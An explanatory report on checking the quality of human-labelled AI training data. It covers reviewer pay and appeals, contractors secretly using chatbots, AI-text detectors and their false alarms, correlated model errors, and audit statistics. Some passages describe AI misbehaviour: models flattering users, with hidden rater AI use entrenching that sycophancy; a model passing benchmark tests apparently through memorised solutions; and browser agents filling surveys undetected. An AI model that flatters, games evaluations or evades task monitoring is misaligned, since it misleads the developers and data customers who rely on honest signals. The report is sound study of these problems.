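Appeals should work well against invented faults, because the writer who loses money has the motive and the knowledge to object. Suppose an invented fault earns a reviewer $5, writers appeal against half of such faults, and managers uphold 80 per cent of the appeals. The reviewer then keeps the $5 six times in ten, so a penalty of $7.50 for each successful appeal, on top of returning the $5, removes the profit on average. This is far less than the $167 needed to deter a careless writer with random checks, because writers do most of the detecting.

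Nobody appeals when a reviewer misses an error, because the writer gains from it and the customer may not notice for months. Spot checks are the only safeguard in CHAI that covers this case, and Cen and colleagues don't report how often managers made them. The sliding scale at least gives reviewers a financial reason to look for errors.

Appeals also take managers' time. With eight reviewers, the researchers could plausibly read every complaint, but the Outlier managers who talked about a numbers game evidently could not or would not. A large vendor that copied the pay scale without the appeals would give reviewers a reason to invent faults and leave writers unable to contest them. If it also chose reviewers based partly on writers' accuracy scores, as CHAI did, it might promote the wrong people.

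Cen and colleagues found that adding the second stage of checking improved the models they trained on the data, which suggests that reviewers did more good than harm. They did not publish a false-correction rate, so it is unclear how much over-correction the pay scale caused. They could have tested whether reviewers reported more faults when doing so paid more by giving them some sets with planted errors and others known to be sound.

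Other projects reward speed as well as accuracy. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, gave each task to two people and scored them on whether their work needed revision and how quickly they finished. If both people's work needed revision, both scored zero. Among those whose work passed the quality check, the top quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base salary. Requiring work to pass a check keeps obviously rushed work from earning a bonus, but how well this works depends on the check. If the checker catches 60 per cent of the errors that people make by rushing, the other 40 per cent will still pass as fast, accurate work.

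CHAI's writers had no speed bonus, although those who wanted promotion had to complete at least one set a day. Omitting the bonus is probably safer when missed details are hard to spot, because a bonus would encourage writers to skimp most on the details that reviewers are least likely to check. A vendor that needs faster work can pay for more writers instead.

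## Contractors' use of AI

For many writing tasks, the quickest way to meet a time target and please a reviewer is to let a chatbot do the work. Vendors generally forbid this, but contractors do it anyway, as some of the Bulba spammers did. When a vendor approves an AI critic, it chooses the model and knows which items the model has affected. But when contractors hide their use of AI, nobody above them knows whether a person or a model made the judgement, or whether the reviewer's opinion came from the same model.

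### How common it is

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of contractors' use of AI. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 experiment, so they already had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. The model correctly classified 99 per cent of the summaries held back from training.

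The researchers then ran the detector on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 21 (46 per cent) as AI-written at a probability cut-off of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) at a cut-off of 98 per cent. The often-quoted range of 33–46 per cent comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20 to 61 per cent, because the sample was small.

The researchers checked the classifier against a log of each worker's typing, copying and pasting. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely in the answer box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted text into the other 41, but this was often phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, which suggests the words probably came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled 10 of those 13 as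 AI-written.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to stop crowd workers from using language models. They asked 720 workers on Prolific, split at random into nine groups, to summarise an abstract. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6 per cent used a language model. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made no clear difference. Directly asking them not to use ChatGPT lowered the estimate to 24.0 per cent, and also showing the abstract as an image, which workers couldn't copy as text, lowered it to 15.9 per cent.

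These figures are out of date, because far more people now use chatbots, and chatbots can read images, so the image is no longer much of an obstacle. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured AI use in July and August 2025 with a short survey about drones. It counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, if they pasted at least once per open question, or if they admitted using AI. By these criteria, 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk were suspected users, though both groups had approval rates above 98 per cent. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together.

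Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure rests on four participants. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance. A vendor therefore can't apply a prevalence figure from one workforce to another.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. More experienced researchers noticed it more often, so some of the other 56 may have missed it. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the expert vendors that supply AI companies, where pay is higher but tasks are longer and a chatbot saves more time.

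### Firings on OpenAI projects

The best evidence of AI use from those vendors is that they keep dismissing contractors for it. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox, who reported on the dismissals in September 2026, that people use AI "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing" that gets somebody removed at once. Another showed Cox what they said was their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which removes anyone it confirms has used AI, told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman has also said that some of its contractors had been using AI to rate AI models' output.

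Cox also obtained instructions for the reviewers who check for AI use by contractors. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use GPTZero or any other detector, because detectors "are not reliable." They are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Signs include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very quick work. If they suspect somebody, the instruction is "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", since contractors who know the signs can hide them.

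Keeping AI out of the reviewer's work is sensible because it stops the reviewer from repeating the writer's mistakes. Banning detectors is harder to defend, because it avoids the false alarms of bad software but leaves reviewers to rely on impressions whose error rate is also unknown. Contractors often post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether it is AI. "Usually the answer is yes," one told Cox, but people post only the examples they already suspect, and agreement among colleagues is not an independent check.

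Secrecy can also harm honest contractors. One who happens to write in a formal, repetitive style learns nothing from an unexplained accusation and cannot answer it. A vendor could keep its clues secret but still name the item and let the writer show how they produced it.

Scale AI's automatic checks include "Human/LLM Likeness", which estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a response, and "Behavioral Risk", which looks for unusual patterns in how a contributor uses the platform. Scale AI says its agents verify every contribution, whereas human reviewers can suspect only the items they open. Automated scores are also easier to test than a reviewer's impressions, because a vendor can run the program on text of known origin. But Scale hasn't published the false-alarm rates, which matter more when every item is checked. A 1 per cent rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000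 honest items.

### How many flags are false

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. A larger share of its flags will be false when AI-written items are rarer.

| Of 1,000 items, AI-written | AI-written items flagged | Human items flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 49 | 75% |

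On a project with little AI use, like the one in the second row, three in four flags fall on contractors who did the work themselves. If a vendor deters AI use but keeps firing people at the same threshold, a growing share of those it fires will be honest.

Judging writers on several items together is much more reliable than judging them on one. An honest writer who submits 20 items has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but a less than 2 per cent chance of four or more. If the vendor acts only on four or more flags, it would still catch a writer who uses AI on a quarter of their items 73 per cent of the time.

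This assumes that a false flag on one item doesn't make a false flag on the next more likely. But the same person writes all 20 items, and a style that triggers the detector once will tend to trigger it again. If the detector wrongly flags a quarter of someone's items, that person has a 77 per cent chance of failing the four-flag test, slightly higher than the chance for a writer who used AI on a quarter of the work.

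### How good detectors are now

OpenAI's reviewers have a point about reliability, but reliability depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.0 and 100.0 per cent of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT about a quarter, and a detector based on the language model RoBERTa 93 per cent. The experiment measured only false alarms, not how much AI-written text the detectors with few false alarms would have missed.

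Leading commercial detectors do much better. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tried GPTZero on ten ChatGPT summaries, and it caught six. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, on 200 human texts and on new text from recent models, and neither made a mistake. Zero false alarms in 200 texts is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, but in a larger test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. At that rate, a project where no one uses AI would see almost no false accusations.

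The same rate may not apply to contractors' work, because a rubric is formulaic even when a person writes it, and a contractor who wants to avoid detection can edit the chatbot's text. Velutharambath and colleagues note that paraphrasing makes detectors considerably less accurate, and that text written by a person and a model together is even harder to identify. Trying to catch such mixed text can also increase false alarms. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI", but when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and GPTZero's less confident verdicts as AI use, GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold.

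Detectors also miss more AI-written text in some languages. In languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent of it and an open model caught 36 per cent. Detectors cannot check a bare preference, such as "answer B is better", because there is no text to examine. Mercor caught people using AI in this kind of work, so it presumably had other evidence.

The worry about non-native writers goes back to a 2023 experiment. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors of that time labelled more than half of a set of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors look for predictable wording, which is common both in language models' output and in the writing of learners with smaller vocabularies. When the researchers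 had ChatGPT make the learners' vocabulary sound more native, the false alarms fell sharply. A contractor writing in a second language could therefore lower the risk of being falsely flagged by having AI edit their work.

More recent evidence complicates this. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts with versions that native speakers had edited by hand. Editing lowered the false-alarm rate of a detector called MAGE from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company Turnitin has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Many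 of the critiques and justifications that contractors write are shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for AI.

A vendor can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own contractors by having native and non-native speakers write items in a supervised session and running the detector on those items. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 per cent for a group of writers, the vendor would need to test about 300 items from that group and find none flagged.

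### Keystrokes, drafts and interviews

A flag is much more informative when the vendor combines it with evidence of how the contractor did the work. In the clean project above, the detector flags 16 AI-written items and 49 human ones. Suppose logs show that 70 per cent of AI-written answers were pasted in whole, as were 10 per cent of human ones, because some honest people write in another program. The vendor then interviews the writers of items that were both flagged and pasted, and asks them to explain their choices. 80 per cent of the AI users and 10 per cent of the honest writers fail the interview.

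| Evidence against an item | AI-written items | Human items | Chance that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Flag and paste | 11.2 | 4.9 | 70% |
| Flag, paste and failed interview | 9.0 | 0.5 | 95% |

The vendor needs only about 16 ten-minute interviews, which take less than three hours in total. It also misses 11 of the 20 AI-written items. That seems a reasonable trade-off when the penalty is dismissal, and the vendor can still send doubtful items for ordinary review without accusing anybody. The calculation assumes that the three kinds of evidence fail for unrelated reasons. But a non-native writer might set off the detector and then do badly in an English interview, so the interview should be in a language the writer speaks well.

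Paste logs miss a contractor who retypes the chatbot's answer. Timing is less useful than people think. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use cited unusually fast work, but Xu and Malkin found no sign that suspected AI users were faster. The suspected users' median time was about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Successive drafts are better evidence because they show false starts and second thoughts, which take effort to fake. The interview tests whether the writer understands the item, which is closer to what the customer is paying for.

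Blocking the paste command can backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants still seemed to use AI. Another 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Keystroke logs were missing for 13.7 per cent, who may have disabled the script.

Software agents that operate a web browser by themselves could make such logs obsolete. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three on the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed it, and its typing triggered neither paste events nor ordinary keyboard events. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent finished only 7 of 30 attempts. A notice in the task may therefore stop some agents, even if it doesn't stop the people using them, until someone finds a prompt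 or product that bypasses it.

Records kept on contractors can put them at risk. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says an intruder got into some of the company's systems in March 2026 through malware in a software tool called LiteLLM and downloaded contractors' personal information. At least seven class actions followed. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that they allege the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, and that plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with its clients. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing, says the screenshots came from personal devices through a monitoring program called Insightful. Courts have yet to test these claims.

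Screenshots of a home computer can include bank statements and private messages, and most of what they record is unrelated to the task. A log of paste events inside the task page would provide much of the same evidence. The vendor could tell contractors in advance what the log records, and delete it once the customer accepts the batch.

### When writer and reviewer ask the same model

Hidden AI use does more damage to a review hierarchy than its effect on any single item suggests. Suppose a writer asks a model the interest question from the first section and gets $1,296. The reviewer, unsure of the arithmetic, asks the same model and gets the same answer. The record then shows two people agreeing, even though only the model worked out the answer.

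Asking the same model many times doesn't help much either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers by the same model to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models would get more of these questions right, but agreement was a poor sign of correctness here.

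Reviewing work with a different model is better than reusing the same one, but the two models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

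Suppose writers submit a model's answers to 1,000 questions, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Reviewers put each question to a model with the same error rate and approve the submitted answer if the two match. In the middle row, the reviewer's model also fails on half of the questions the writer's model got wrong, and in 60 per cent of those cases it gives the same wrong answer, as in Kim and colleagues' data. In the last row, the two models' errors are unrelated, and their wrong answers match only by chance.

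| Model the reviewer consults | Items approved | Wrong items among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same one, giving the same answers | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| A different one with some shared errors | 880 | 30 (3.4%) |
| A different one with unrelated errors | 813 | 3 (0.4%) |

In the top row, review has achieved nothing, even though the vendor's agreement rate is 100 per cent. In the middle row, the two models disagree on 120 items, 70 of which are wrong, so a person who checked only those 120 would see most of the errors.

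Gold items can't distinguish a careful contractor from one who carefully copies ChatGPT if ChatGPT can answer them correctly. An auditor who also consults the model will confirm both the writer's answer and the reviewer's approval, so the customer receives an answer that three people have approved but that came from one model.

### Teaching a model its own preferences

Customers mostly buy human feedback to correct a model's mistakes. A contractor who asks the model for the answer gives back what the customer already had. This is worst when a project requires questions that the model fails, because if the contractor has the same model write the ideal answer, that answer will contain the failure the customer wanted to fix.

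Raters' use of AI can also distort preference data, though less visibly. Suppose a model tends to flatter its users, and the developer collects comparisons to train this out. People choose the more flattering answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, but the model would choose it in 70. If 30 per cent of the raters submit the model's verdict as their own, the flattering answer wins 49 of 100 comparisons, and the data provides almost no signal against flattery. Once more than a third of raters do this, the flattering answer wins most comparisons, and training will strengthen the tendency it was meant to remove.

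According to Cox, contractors on Project Lily check that ChatGPT's replies are not too sycophantic and don't make it sound human. A contractor who asks ChatGPT whether a reply is sycophantic is relying on a model that may itself be sycophantic.

There is some evidence that models answer questions of opinion differently from people. When Xu and Malkin asked what drone operators should do with personal data, 29.6 per cent of the answers apparently written without AI mentioned deleting it, compared with 11.1 per cent of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers covered more themes but resembled one another more. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model to mark another's answers. The judging model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

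### Why a ban may not be worth it

A serious argument for letting contractors use AI is that forbidding it makes an item worse when the contractor is less accurate than the model. By early 2023, several studies had found that language models labelled text more accurately than crowd workers, and Veselovsky and colleagues cited them even while warning about hidden use. Peng and colleagues showed that the best models of 2026 are about as good as trained annotators at checking rubric criteria.

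In the 2023 prevention experiment, AI-written summaries kept 40 per cent of the essential keywords, and human ones kept 31 per cent. Among summaries that the classifier labelled human-written, a direct request not to use AI lowered keyword retention by 6.2 per cent, so Veselovsky and colleagues warned that preventing AI use may conflict with getting good work. Keyword retention is a crude measure of quality because copying phrases raises it, but a customer commissioning summaries would care about it.

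A strict ban on AI also most hurts the people who obey it. Someone working in a second language may need Grammarly to write a clear comment, while a colleague who ignores the ban has a chatbot write the whole thing. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about acceptable use, only 14 of the 120 who answered said AI was never acceptable, and 61 said some help was acceptable in certain cases, most often for polishing language.

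Whether AI help is good for the customer depends on what the customer wants from the data. Suppose unaided writers get 20 per cent of 1,000 factual items wrong and the model gets 10 per cent wrong, with errors that are independent of the writers'. In the first row of the table, the usual reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct items. In the second, the writers submit the model's answers, and reviewers who consult the same model catch 10 per cent of the errors and spoil nothing. In the third, software compares each unaided writer's answer with the model's, and another person settles the 273 or so disagreements, getting 90 per cent right.

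| Arrangement | Wrong items per 1,000 | Model's 100 mistakes put right |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided writer, unaided reviewer | 104 | About 90 |
| Writer and reviewer both use the model | 90 | 10 |
| Unaided writer compared with the model, third person settles disagreements | About 34 | About 84 |

Hidden AI use produces slightly fewer errors than unaided work, so a customer who measures only the error rate might be pleased with it. But it corrects hardly any of the model's mistakes, and the customer could have had the same answers without paying anyone. Open use in the third arrangement gives the lowest error rate and nearly as many corrections as unaided work. The real figures would be worse, because questions that are hard for models are often hard for people too. The benefit comes from comparing two separate judgements, so the vendor has to know which one came from the model.

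### Rules for permitted use

A rule that allows contractors to use AI has to start by requiring them to disclose it. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest recording which tool a worker used, what it was used for (such as correcting grammar or writing a draft) and how much the worker relied on it. A reviewer can use this record to look for mistakes that a particular model often makes, preferably after forming a first opinion of the item.

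Workers do not reliably disclose AI use, even when promised no penalty. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, the researchers promised that admitting AI use would not affect anyone's pay or account, but only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants did. Building the permitted model into the task page is safer than relying on disclosure, because software can then record what the model wrote and what the contractor changed. CHAI's captioning system worked roughly this way. Contractors then have less reason to open a chatbot in another window, and the vendor can treat hidden use more seriously.

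Writers and reviewers should also use different models, and neither should use the model that the data will train. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. The vendor should test candidate models on its own gold items, including hard ones, and pick a pair with few errors in common. Even a good pair will share some errors, so people still need to check a sample of the items on which both models agree.

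All work on projects that collect opinions or preferences, or that look for a model's failures, needs to be done without AI. On other projects, the vendor could set aside a random share of items for unaided work and compare them with the rest. If unaided writers get 20 per cent of items wrong and assisted writers 10 per cent, about 200 items of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference, provided that both sets are checked in the same way by someone who doesn't know which is which. For the unaided share, Xu and Malkin suggest a locked-down browser of the kind universities use for remote exams. It is intrusive, but the vendor would need it for only a small part of the work, and the unaided items can also be used to measure the detector's false alarms.

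## Estimating the errors that remain and their effect on the model

Blind review, better pay rules and limits on AI use should all reduce errors, but the vendor needs an audit to find out how many are left. The audit also has to show what kinds of error remain, because some do much more damage in training than others.

### Drawing and checking the sample

An audit that measures accuracy has four steps:

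1. Once the last tier has finished, draw items at random from the whole batch, including those that no reviewer opened. Nobody in the pipeline should know in advance which items these will be.
2. Hide the names, edits, scores and comments of the earlier tiers. If an item has a checkable answer, the auditor works it out before seeing the writer's.
3. Choose auditors whom the reviewers did not train, supervise or promote. At least one of them should judge the answers without relying on the project's guideline, or a faulty rule will pass as correct.
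4. For each error, record what is wrong, how serious it is and the likely cause, such as a slip, an unclear guideline, low effort or gaming.

The vendor should look up an item's history only after the auditor has given a verdict. If the vendor has kept the writer's first version, it can separate the errors that reviewers missed from those they introduced. In the running example, one tier of review leaves 104 wrong items in 1,000. Reviewers missed 80 of these errors and introduced the other 24. A sample of 200 items would contain about 21 errors, about five of them introduced by reviewers.

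Auditors should not see AI models' answers before making their own judgments. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes the correction of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. The people correcting them could not see the outputs of the models under test, so they could not drift towards any model's reasoning. The researchers still expected another review to change their error counts slightly.

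Preference data needs a further category for items with no clear answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset built by people and AI models together, and reports that even trained annotators kept meeting pairs they could not confidently decide. An auditor who has to call every label right or wrong will count such cases as errors more or less at random. If 10 of 200 labels are clearly wrong and another 16 are debatable, the vendor should report both numbers. The error rate is 5 per cent if all the debatable labels count as acceptable and 13 per cent if none do.

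### Why approval and agreement don't measure accuracy

The approval rates and agreement scores that vendors already have cannot replace an audit. An approval rate, for example, can rise because reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose writers get 200 of 1,000 items wrong. A reviewer who objects to 60 per cent of the wrong items and 3 per cent of the sound ones approves 85.6 per cent of the batch, and 9.3 per cent of the approved items are wrong. A less careful reviewer who objects to 20 per cent of the wrong items and 1 per cent of the sound ones approves 95.2 per cent of the batch, and 16.8 per cent of the approved items are wrong.

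Agreement has a different weakness. On a yes-or-no question, as Joglekar and colleagues point out, two workers agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree on this share of tasks:

q = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two workers who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of tasks. A perfect worker and one who is wrong 18 per cent of the time agree equally often, as do two workers who have misread the instructions and are each wrong 90 per cent of the time.

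A third worker makes it possible to solve for each person's error rate, provided that everyone is right more often than wrong:

p₁ = ½ − ½√[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)]

If the three pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of tasks, the formula gives error rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the formula needs no answer key but fails when workers share errors. Suppose a bad guideline makes all three workers wrong on the same tenth of the tasks, and each independently gets 10 per cent of the remaining tasks wrong. Each pair then agrees on 83.8 per cent of tasks, and the formula gives each worker an error rate of about 9 per cent, although the true rate is 19 per cent.

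Some projects report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The two groups that checked rubric criteria for Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4 per cent of cases and had a kappa of 0.808, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. Kappa still counts cases where both groups made the same mistake as agreement.

### Ten errors in 200 items

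Suppose an audit finds 10 errors in 200 items. The best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. A vendor that promised a customer no more than 4 per cent therefore can't tell from this audit whether it has kept the promise. Finding 40 errors in 800 items would narrow the interval to between about 3.6 and 6.8 per cent. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so a sample of 200 items gives nearly as precise an estimate for a batch of 200,000 as for one of 2,000.

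Individual contractors' error rates are much less certain. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who gets 1 of 3 tasks wrong with one who gets 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an observed error rate of one third, but the first worker's true rate could be from about 1 to 91 per cent, and the second's from 17 to 53 per cent. An audit of a whole batch will rarely include enough items from any one writer to justify dismissing them.

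The range also assumes that the vendor drew each item separately. Picking ten writers and checking 20 items from each may be more convenient, but one writer's items tend to be wrong in the same way. If the correlation between two items by the same writer is 0.1, those 200 items give only about as much precision as 69 items drawn separately.

Standards can also change during a project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends periodic audits. Small audits can easily miss a change. If the error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent between two audits of 200 items each, the vendor has a slightly less than 50 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, it would need about 430 items in each audit.

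### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they catch 70 per cent of errors and wrongly fault 1 per cent of sound items. If e is the true error rate, they will report 0.70e + 0.01(1 − e), so an observed rate of 5 per cent means

e = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 5.8 per cent

Of 200 items, about 12 are wrong. The auditor finds eight of them, misses three or four, and marks two correct items as wrong. Correcting for the auditor's mistakes widens the confidence interval for the error rate to between about 2 and 12 per cent.

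The estimate is sensitive to both rates. If the auditor catches 50 per cent of errors, the estimate rises to 8.2 per cent. If the auditor catches 70 per cent but wrongly faults 3 per cent of sound items, the estimate falls to 3.0 per cent. An auditor who wrongly faulted 5 per cent of sound items would report ten errors in a batch that had none.

False alarms take little work to remove, because a second person has only ten findings to recheck. Errors that the auditor missed could be in any of the other 190 items. The vendor can estimate the number of missed errors by using seeded errors or by having two people check the same items.

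### Estimating errors that neither checker found

Suppose two people check a batch without seeing each other's work. One finds 40 errors and the other 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first checker found 20 of the second's 30, or two thirds. If that is also the share of all errors that the first checker finds, the 40 are two thirds of the total:

total errors = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors out of an estimated 60, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. With numbers this small, the total number of errors could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70.

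The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both checkers to find. In a batch of 100 errors with the earlier mix of easy and hard ones, each checker finds 60, including 45 that both find, so the estimate is only 80. Errors that neither checker could recognise, such as those from a false rule they both believe, don't affect the calculation.

False alarms raise the estimate because two checkers seldom report the same nonexistent error. If five of the first checker's 40 findings and five of the second's 30 are mistaken, the correct estimate is 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44 errors. Someone should therefore confirm the findings before calculating the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the checkers use very different methods and so tend to find different errors.

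### Outside audits of checked data

Customers rarely see a measured error rate. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) examined the forms that researchers fill in when they publish a dataset. The forms cover where the data came from and who labelled it, but they mostly don't measure its quality, and there is no standard way to do so. The best figures therefore come from people who rechecked published data.

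OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change counts as correct. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the set is meant for evaluating models, but faulty tests would do the same harm in reinforcement learning as faulty rubrics. In 2024, experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

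OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what a closer look found. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious faults:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
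- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1 per cent had assorted problems.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems, rather than sampling at random, because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a faulty test is one reason a model fails. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. Even if all the others were sound, that is about 16 per cent of the 500, a large share to remain after three independent reviews.

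Reviewers who check only the problems a model fails will also miss some errors. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the solutions in training. If a test rejects correct answers that don't use a particular function name, a model that remembers the name will still pass, and these reviewers won't examine the problem.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 problems. AI agents then assessed these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the whole set. Engineers, five per problem, formed their own views before seeing the automatic analysis and put the number at 249, or 34.1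 per cent.

The two totals can't be used in the two-checker calculation, because both groups looked only at problems the filter had flagged and would have missed any faulty ones among the other 445. Some probably exist, since the engineers and the agents differed most on tests that were too lenient. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents' for 4.1 per cent. The best models already pass 80.3 per cent of the 731 problems, so they must pass at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken.

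### Outside audits of preference data

Preferences are harder to audit because there are no tests to run on them. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a Google study, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that clash with the labels of similar items. They measured the probability a language model assigned to a human label, then measured it again after showing the model a similar labelled example. If the example made the label much less likely, or the label fitted badly with its neighbours in some other way, they sent the label to a second AI model to arbitrate.

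One of the datasets Song and colleagues used, HelpSteer2, contains answers that people graded from 0 to 4. Of 8,433 answers with the top grade, the method flagged 344. These gave 70 pairs in which a flagged answer was matched with a similar answer that had a very low grade, and the arbitrator found a real contradiction in 18 of them (25.7 per cent). In 70 comparison pairs whose top-graded answers the method had not flagged, the arbitrator found four (5.7 per cent). The faults in the bad answers with top grades included made-up citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that raters may have liked the fluent, tidy writing in these answers.

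They also audited HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. In its test portion of 8,552 pairs, the method flagged 450 and the arbitrator confirmed 191 errors. This count includes only the errors the search found, so it does not give an error rate for the dataset. The arbitrator faulted 31.5 per cent of flagged records, but it also faulted 18.4 per cent of records chosen at random.

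The arbitrator may not be reliable enough for the second percentage to be alarming. When Song and colleagues compared different arbitrator models, any two agreed on only 60 to 68 per cent of cases. If an arbitrator catches 70 per cent of wrong labels and wrongly faults 10 per cent of good ones, an observed rate of 18.4 per cent means that about 14 per cent of labels are wrong. If it still catches 70 per cent but wrongly faults 15 per cent, about 6 per cent are wrong. Choosing between these estimates would take a careful human audit of a few hundred random pairs.

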